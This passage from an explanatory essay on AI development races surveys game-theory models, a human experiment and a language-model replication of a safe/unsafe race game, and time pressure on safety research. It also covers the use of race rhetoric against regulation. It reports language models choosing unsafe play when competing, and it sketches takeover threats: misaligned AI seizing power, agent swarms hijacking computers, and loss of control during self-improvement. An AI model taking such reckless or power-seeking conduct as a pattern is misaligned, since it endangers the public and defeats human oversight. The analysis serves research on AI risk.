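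*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives this reading some support. It adds to the model an agreement by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit. This reduces both what a winner keeps and what a loser misses out on, which has exactly the same effect in the equations as lower enmity. Suppose that two teams start at e = 1 and promise half the prize to causes that they value as much as their own profits. Their effective enmity is then 0.5, and with public information the risk falls from 67% to 42%. If sharing the prize makes developers more careful, persuading them that the winner will take everything should make them less careful.

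Race talk also draws attention to who is ahead, and teams can learn about their rivals' capabilities from visible rankings. In autumn 2026, anyone could watch Google and Anthropic overtake each other on a public index. This argument is weaker than the one about enmity, because developers already know a good deal about their own models, and learning about their rivals' models can raise or lower the risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a similarly mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover that they are far apart.

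### What the model leaves out

In this model, the race happens once. Teams choose their precautions, one team wins, and no team can monitor, punish or make agreements with its rivals. Some newer models, including those in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), represent a race over time.

In the model, every precaution also slows a team down by the same amount and brings it no benefit until the end of the race. Real precautions slow teams by different amounts, and competition may encourage some of them if Zuckerberg is right that customers will reward alignment. The model fits better when a precaution takes months and customers never notice it, as with a delay in training.

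The teams in the model draw their capabilities at random from the same range, and all feel the same enmity, e, towards every rival. Real developers probably mind losing to some rivals much more than to others, which a single value of e cannot describe. An American company, for example, might be fairly relaxed about losing to one competitor but dread losing to a Chinese one.

The model also assumes that no team thinks a disaster is worse than losing to a rival it fully opposes, since e = 1 makes the two equal. That is an odd assumption about a disaster that might kill everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops it. In that paper's model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with losing, pausing is in each state's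 own best interest. If they think it would be less bad, they may race even though they know that racing will probably end badly, and the temptation is greatest when they are nearly level. So whether rational competitors must cut precautions depends on how bad they think a disaster would be, as well as on how much they want to win.

Fear of disaster does not always stop companies from racing, though. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda, quoted in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not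 it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain how an executive could sincerely warn about the technology and still sincerely spend billions on it.

In the same model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each can then fund both speed and safety.

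### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single contest with a race of many rounds. In each round a developer works either safely, at a cost and at a speed of 1, or unsafely, without that cost and at a higher speed, v. The developers share a modest market income every round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race wins a very large prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If others catch a developer working unsafely, it earns nothing for that round.

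Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than assuming that developers calculate perfectly. Some players always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then repeat whatever their opponent did last.

In a short race, of about 100 steps, the final prize dwarfs the income along the way. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they get there v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better by being safe when (1 − p)v is less than 1, which is to say when

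p > 1 − 1/v.

But that is not enough to make safety spread. Call half the prize one unit. A safe player earns one unit against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one, which makes three units in total, again v times as fast and with probability 1 − p of keeping them. Safe play comes out ahead only when

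p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development better for the players as a group, and the players choose it. Above 78%, the danger is so great that safe play spreads by itself. They call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where all the players end up developing unsafely even though they would be better off developing safely. They argue that in a short race, regulation is needed only in this zone.

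That conclusion considers only the developers, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what developers earn. They checked that their results for short races still hold if all the competitors share the damage from a setback, but the model doesn't include harm to customers or bystanders. Developers could therefore accept a one-in-four chance of a serious AI accident even if everyone else found it intolerable.

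In a long race, where the prize is a million steps away, regular income matters more than finishing first, and safe strategies dominate except where the risk is low. The players can then be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks. The chance of being caught is mostly what restrains unsafe developers in a long race.

With more than two competitors, the dilemma zone grows in both kinds of race. In a short race, there is no longer a zone where safety spreads by itself, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins.

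In a later model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that every player competes equally with every other. They arranged players in networks where a few have many connections and most have only a few, as is often true of companies. Unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry through its few best-connected members.

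If Han and colleagues are right, developers' beliefs about the length of the race matter a great deal. They wrote that rhetoric about the race, and about how close AGI is, might strongly influence the outcome, but left this for future work. Sergey Brin's phrase "final race" suggests to Google's engineers a short race in which the prize outweighs everything else. Jensen Huang also describes a competition when he speaks of a "very long-term race", but someone who believed him would have less reason to skip a test this year.

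### People in a two-company race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the repeated-race model, on which Han was first author, into a game for people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they recruited 471 people through an online platform, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

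In every round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. A player also earned points each round, as follows.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

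The higher the risk of a setback, the less two reckless players could expect to earn. Over nine rounds, the average game length under these rules, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and only 7 in the 90% group. But even in the 90% group, players had a strong incentive to play unsafe once, because a single unsafe round against a rival who was always safe would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected 99 points.

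Participants chose Unsafe about 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting the data. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would play unsafely.

The 10% group played unsafely more often than the others, but the groups were not directly comparable. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results, and recruited the groups at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and the other personal details they had recorded, the differences between the groups from the second round onwards were no longer statistically significant.

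The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The strongest was imitation. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The finding in the study's title, that falling behind leads players to take more risks, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so the player who was behind took more risks. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, those ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Even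 the finding about imitation fell just short of significance in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered. Both patterns are plausible but need an experiment designed to test them.

The rules of the game may also have encouraged players who were behind to gamble. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a losing player risked nothing by playing Unsafe unless it won them the game. But an AI disaster of the kind Armstrong and colleagues had in mind would hurt the losers too, and a company that is behind would still face lawsuits and angry customers if a rushed product did harm.

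Experiments like this are useful because the researcher controls the incentives. The participants had no investors, ideology or foreign enemy, and the prize was £2, yet most choices were unsafe even when two reckless players could expect to lose nearly everything. The result makes it harder to blame unsafe development entirely on greedy or fanatical executives. It doesn't prove that competition was the cause, because every participant had a rival. Measuring the effect of competition would require a comparison group of people who faced the same risks alone.

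The percentages also don't measure how often real companies cut precautions. Boards, lawyers, engineers and regulators all have a say in a company's decision, and its consequences last for years. Companies can also negotiate with one another, which the participants could not. Participants saw every move their rival made and the exact risk it had built up, whereas OpenAI says it doesn't know whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. If people copy unsafe behaviour they can see, companies may also copy unsafe behaviour they only suspect, but the experiment didn't test this.

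### Language models in the same game

A month after that study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same game. The team included both researchers from the earlier study. Each model played against copies of itself under the same three levels of risk. The team compared 60 sequences of play from each model, 420 in all, with those of the 340 people.

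| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but otherwise had little in common with human players. People's choices depended mainly on what their opponent had just done, which carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted their next move, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Individual people also varied far more than repeated runs of any one model. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, people's games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

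It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each round, it chose Unsafe in 61% of decisions instead of 52%. In some versions of the game, its choices also depended on which of two meaningless letters stood for the safe option.

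The researchers also ran larger races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model showed the steady rise one might expect from the theory that more competitors mean more danger. But this was a weak test, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

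The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues told models what attitude to risk their company's executive had. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference. These models are a poor guide to how human competitors behave, but a company that let them make competitive decisions could change how much risk they took by rewriting a sentence in their instructions.

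## How racing shortens the time for safety work

In the race models, a team becomes less safe only by choosing to take fewer precautions. A real developer can also run out of time. Even if it keeps every test and every safety researcher, a faster race leaves those researchers fewer months before the next, more capable model arrives. Competition reduces the time available in three ways: it brings in money and labour that speed up capability gains, it shortens the gap between finishing a model and releasing it, and it gives developers a reason to start using AI sooner to build its successor.

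### More money and labour

For at least a decade, developers have improved models largely by training them with more data and computing power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that better models also attract investment, which pays for more and better chips. Competition speeds up this cycle, because a company that waits to see whether the spending pays off may have too few chips to catch up.

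Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made capital investments of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026, they planned to spend up to $740 billion that year, about 80% more than in 2025. Fortune put the plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Not all of this spending is racing, since the companies also need data centres to run the models that customers already use, but it brings more capable models closer whatever the motive.

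Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that competition also pushes developers to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities. Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Nobody knows what safety's share would be without competitors.

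### Less time between finishing and release

A finished model loses commercial value while it waits for release, because better models keep coming out. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

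The record score rises by 14 points a year, so a model that would have set a record when its training ended falls 7 points behind during six months of testing. Few leads are that large. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, it led OpenAI's best model by less than one point, which is well within the index's margin of error. On the trend, a rival would close that gap in about three weeks.

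New records have also become more frequent. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly a year passed before another model beat it on the index. Between September 2024 and October 2025, a new record-holder appeared every 65 days on average, and from then until June 2026, every 41 days. The record had reached 174 by November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, so it had risen since June at about twice the rate of the earlier trend. These dates measure the pressure to release, not how long any company tested its model, though some companies have responded to that pressure by shortening tests.

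Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, AI development is safe as long as a developer builds no system more capable than it can safely handle. A test can warn the developer that it is about to exceed that limit. But the warning is of little use if competition makes it impossible to stop, so racing reduces the value of safety research that companies have already done.

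### AI at work on its successor

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

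It is harder to tell how much faster this makes the research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both estimates could be right, since researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

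A small lead in automated research could keep growing, so automating research is harder to resist than rushing a single release. It also leaves people less time to understand each model before it helps build the next one.

### OpenAI's case for starting early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that the world would cope better with a gradual transition to AGI than with a sudden one. It said companies should release weaker systems first and learn from them while the stakes were low. In a footnote that readers picked out in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that the "takeoff" from there to much more powerful systems could be fast or slow. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff.

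The argument depends on a compute overhang, the researchers' term for computing power that exists but that nobody has yet used to build the most capable models possible. If developers stopped work for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, whoever started again could make a very large jump at once. Developers who push ahead while computing power is scarce have to advance in smaller steps. Vox noted in 2023 that high costs would also keep the number of competitors down and make them easier to regulate. OpenAI was in effect proposing to accept less time before powerful models existed in exchange for more time afterward.

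The number of competitors has not stayed low. By early August 2026, at least eight developers, three of them Chinese, had models that matched or beat the record score Google had set on Epoch AI's index the previous November. The companies have also kept spending heavily to add computing power instead of only using what already existed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked why someone worried about an overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman was doing. Another thought ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made it harder for developers to coordinate.

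OpenAI was right that progress could come in small steps, since the index rose in almost a straight line for nearly two years. But the steps have been quick and have lately become quicker. OpenAI also expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and the leaders of several companies called for this in September 2026. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited, but so far there is little sign that its early start has led to a slower transition later.

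### Whether slower models mean slower safety research

Some people defend speed by arguing that alignment research needs the best models. Anthropic holds that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Their view is plausible, because researchers can't be sure that what they learn from a weak model will hold for a strong one, and because strong models can do some of the research themselves. If the companies are right, slowing model development also slows the research meant to make the models safe.

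Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this for the sake of argument but reply that racing still means less safety work gets done by the time it matters. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of frontier models before a more capable one replaces it.

For example, suppose that safety researchers complete one unit of work per month with the first generation of models, two with the second and four with the third. If each generation lasts six months, they complete 42 units before the fourth arrives. If each lasts three months, they complete 21. The relevant measure for safety is how much work researchers have done when a given level of capability arrives. In the fast case they will have done more by any given date, because better models speed up the research, but they will also be facing more dangerous models by then.

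The calculation assumes that racing doesn't increase the amount of safety work done per month at each level. A race that brought in much more money could increase it if companies spent enough of that money on safety. But if racing doubled their speed, they would have to double their monthly safety work just to make up for the lost time.

Some of the necessary work doesn't depend on frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention laws, political agreements between China and the United States, and ways to keep dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. Legislators need time to deliberate, and AI can't speed that up indefinitely. Racing also encourages companies to be secretive, which leaves the public less able to take part.

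### What an extra year is worth

Amodei agrees that safety researchers need capable models, so he dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023 but wants developers to slow down now. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. This is the main reason for his three-step plan to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic had already written in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause so that alignment research could keep up, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

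Amodei's case against a pause in 2023 is stronger for laboratory research than for politics. Even without a powerful model to study, governments could have used extra years to write laws and train inspectors. But they might not have, because they often regulate only after a danger becomes visible.

Delay can also do harm. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) discusses an analysis by Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people now alive. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, some of them will die waiting for it each year. Bostrom therefore finds that a slowdown of at most a few years is usually worthwhile, even if the initial risk from superintelligence is as high as 99%. How long a slowdown is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls during it.

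Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, favours a longer delay, partly because he gives a lot of weight to future generations. He puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and assumes that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of a permanent catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy for at least the first few years.

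Amodei's position fits this way of counting, because he is claiming that a year's delay would have reduced the risk very little in 2023 but would reduce it a great deal now. Carlsmith's threshold is low enough that even a modest reduction in risk would have justified waiting in 2023, so Amodei's position holds only if the reduction would have been close to zero.

### A worked schedule

This example uses invented numbers to show why the timing of a delay matters. Suppose that making a dangerous level of AI safe takes 20 months of work. Researchers can do 12 months of it at any time, but the other 8 require the last generation of models before the dangerous one.

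Suppose that researchers need 12 months for general safety work and another 8 months for work that requires the last generation. On a 24-month schedule, with the last generation available for the final 8 months, they can finish both, with 4 months to spare before the last generation arrives. If a race cuts the schedule to 16 months and the last stage to 4, they still have the 12 months they need for the general work, but only 4 of the 8 months they need with the last generation.

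| Schedule | Months before the last generation | Months with the last generation | Months of work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, no race | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 months, race | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Race plus 4 months early | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Race plus 4 months late | 12 | 8 | 0 |

Adding 4 months at the end of the race lets researchers finish the work, but adding them at the start doesn't help, because researchers already have enough time for everything they can do without the last generation. In general, with *a* months before the last generation and *b* months with it, the work left undone is the larger of 8 − *b* and 20 − (*a* + *b*), or zero if both are negative.

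The third and fourth schedules both last 20 months. In 2023, OpenAI argued, roughly, that an early start would turn the third into the fourth by using up months at the beginning and making the later stage longer. Amodei argues that now is the time to add months.

### Whether the work divides so neatly

The example treats early and late work as separate, but good early work, such as building better tools for inspecting models, could shorten the late work. If every 2 extra months at the start saved 1 month at the end, adding 4 early months would cut the shortfall from 4 months to 2. Rather than being useless, an early delay would then be half as useful as a late one of the same length.

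AI could also speed up the late work. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting score and the best achievable score on a safety research problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI doubled the speed of all the late work, researchers could finish it in the 4 months the race leaves them. But much of alignment has no such score to improve. For example, nobody can simply measure whether a model would behave well in a situation that has never arisen.

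The same agents can build the next model. If they double the speed of capability research too, the last stage shrinks from 4 months to 2, and researchers again have half the time they need. So AI relieves the time pressure only if it speeds up safety work more than capability research. OpenAI set a similar condition in 2023, when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

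Some of the work may also have to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before, so extra researchers or agents can't shorten it much. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such sequential research. If so, a year or two at the end would be far too little, and the years before 2023 mattered as much as any since.

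The weakest assumption is that developers can tell which generation is the last. Carlsmith warns against planning for a single pause after which the race resumes. He would prefer developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, with the option to wait whenever they fall short. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a delay now comes late, when it is most useful. But if the dangerous models are several generations further off, a delay now is early, and developers will have to slow down again when they reach those models.

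## Whether rivals are racing, and how belief in a race can start one

Companies and governments that cut time for safety work usually justify it by saying that somebody else would not have waited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examined this reasoning in detail, accepted many of its assumptions, and still concluded that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

They wrote mainly about countries. In their description, a racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals'. Some American officials have recommended more or less this. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

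### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the case rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all the others.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing, or probably will.

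These claims are about national self-interest, so a Chinese official could use them as easily as an American one. Someone can accept them without believing that the world would be better off if a particular country won.

If all four are true, each country faces a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs for one country. The rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
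|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing brings a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model had much the same problem.

### Doubts about the prize

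Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first object that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They describe five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Misaligned AI could seize power, or a small group could seize it using AI that obeys them. A state could go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Rapid disruptions could pile up until societies broke down, or people could gradually hand over control to AI because they had to in order to compete. Alignment research directly addresses only the first of these, so a country that planned to solve alignment and then win the race would still face the other four.

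They also think a race would make nuclear war more likely. AI might help a state find its enemy's submarines and missile launchers, and an enemy that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to fire them early. Faster weapons and decisions would also leave leaders less time to notice a false alarm.

Because of these dangers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. This makes a race worse for everybody but doesn't change what either country should do, since 1 is still better than 0.

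They then question whether the winner would dominate. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but the rival in a close race would be just a little behind. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might need its rival to be back at step 15 to dominate it. The rival can stay closer than that by stealing the leading model, training its own model on the leading model's answers, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Catching up also generally takes less effort than pushing the frontier forward.

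Specialists in international security disagree about how much AGI would change the military balance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether it would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They reply that states might still become quick to attack in a crisis if they merely feared losing their deterrent.

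The best answer to these doubts is that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one before rivals had time to steal or copy anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a country would be most likely to lose control of its own AI during this process, and if it did, no country would hold the advantage. This is a good reason to fear winning this way, but it doesn't show that a decisive lead is impossible, and someone who is confident that the leader could keep control won't find it persuasive.

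### When racing pays

Because of their doubts about the prize, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff when both countries hold back. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds back, a country does equally well by racing or holding back. If its rival races, it does better by racing. A country that sees even a tiny chance of its rival racing should therefore still race.

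Their conclusion therefore depends on a third change. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mostly because countries that aren't racing could do safety research together, agree on rules for testing, and check that the other side is keeping to them. Mutual restraint is now the best result for both countries, but holding back alone is still the worst. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare, but a hunter who stays alone gets nothing.

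In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, both racing 2, and holding back alone 0. Let p be the probability that the rival races. The expected payoffs are

holding back: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

racing: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p.

Racing is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, which means

p > 1/3.

The threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. A country that races when its rival would have held back gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A country that holds back when its rival races gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Because the second loss is twice as large, the country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least twice as likely to hold back as to race.

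The same calculation gives a threshold for each version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Racing is better if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | anything |
| With higher risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | anything |
| With a smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 0 |
| With gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 2/3 |
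| The example above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | above 1/3 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so one third and two thirds are not estimates for real countries. The table is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks winning alone would be better than mutual restraint should want to race even if the rival is doing nothing, while someone who thinks mutual restraint would be better needs to know what the rival is doing before deciding whether to race.

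Roussel and colleagues' model allows for a race so dangerous that losing it would be better. The payoff when both countries race is then below 0. If mutual restraint is also better than winning alone, a country should hold back even when it is sure that its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race whatever happened, because they don't think any real rival is certain to.

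### How talk can start a race

Suppose that two countries have the payoffs in the example, and each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is racing. Holding back is worth 3 to each of them and racing 2.75, so both hold back. Then a newspaper falsely reports that country B has a secret AGI programme, which raises country A's estimate to 40%. For A, holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A starts to race. B sees new data centres going up in A, concludes that A is racing, and starts an AGI programme of its own, so the false report will look correct to anyone who checks it a year later. Each country now gets 2 instead of 4.

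A false report of a race can start one even if A's government doesn't believe it. A might know that B is holding back, but worry that B has heard American-style speeches about winning and expects A to race. B would then have good reason to race, so A would too. Officials who talk about a race to impress voters are also telling foreign governments to expect them to race.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both countries race regardless of their estimates, so people who accept those payoffs have little reason to worry about how anyone talks. The example gives each country a single choice, but real governments choose again every year and can watch each other build. A country that wanted to calm its rival would have time to try.

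Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the story of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. A government that believes the story might weaken its safety rules or refuse to negotiate when its supposed rival is doing nothing unusual. A real race adds the dangers of two sides reacting to each other, including war. Rendall and colleagues think either superpower might risk a nuclear confrontation to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give reasons for doubt, since both countries have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for alternatives to the race story that would encourage people to collaborate.

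There is some anecdotal evidence that race talk has changed what people do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the Trump administration's new AI plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is what one would expect in a stag hunt, but it is one person's remark, which an American researcher at the meeting passed on to Transformer.

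### The race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a country should win the race first and regulate afterwards. If two rival countries reason this way, both end up with dangerous technology and few rules.

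The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is his main example. Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January and asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the proposal it then sent in, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and argued that state laws on AI could undermine national security. Google, in its own proposal, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's proposal, which cited the rivalry even to argue for looser copyright rules.

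The finished plan gave the companies much of what they wanted. In it, the administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from regulating AI and buy more AI for the government. According to ArcaMax, the administration wrote that the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for America to keep its lead.

Abiri shows that officials and companies used the race to argue against rules, but it is harder to show that the race changed their minds. Companies rarely welcome regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg was already warning senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when they questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data. People can also use the rivalry to ask for more oversight. In its submission, Anthropic urged the government to develop the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly for national security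 risks.

The race argument doesn't always persuade lawmakers, either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended the Senate's decision. It argued that Beijing can order people to use AI but Americans will adopt it only if they trust it, so weaker protections could make America lose the race.

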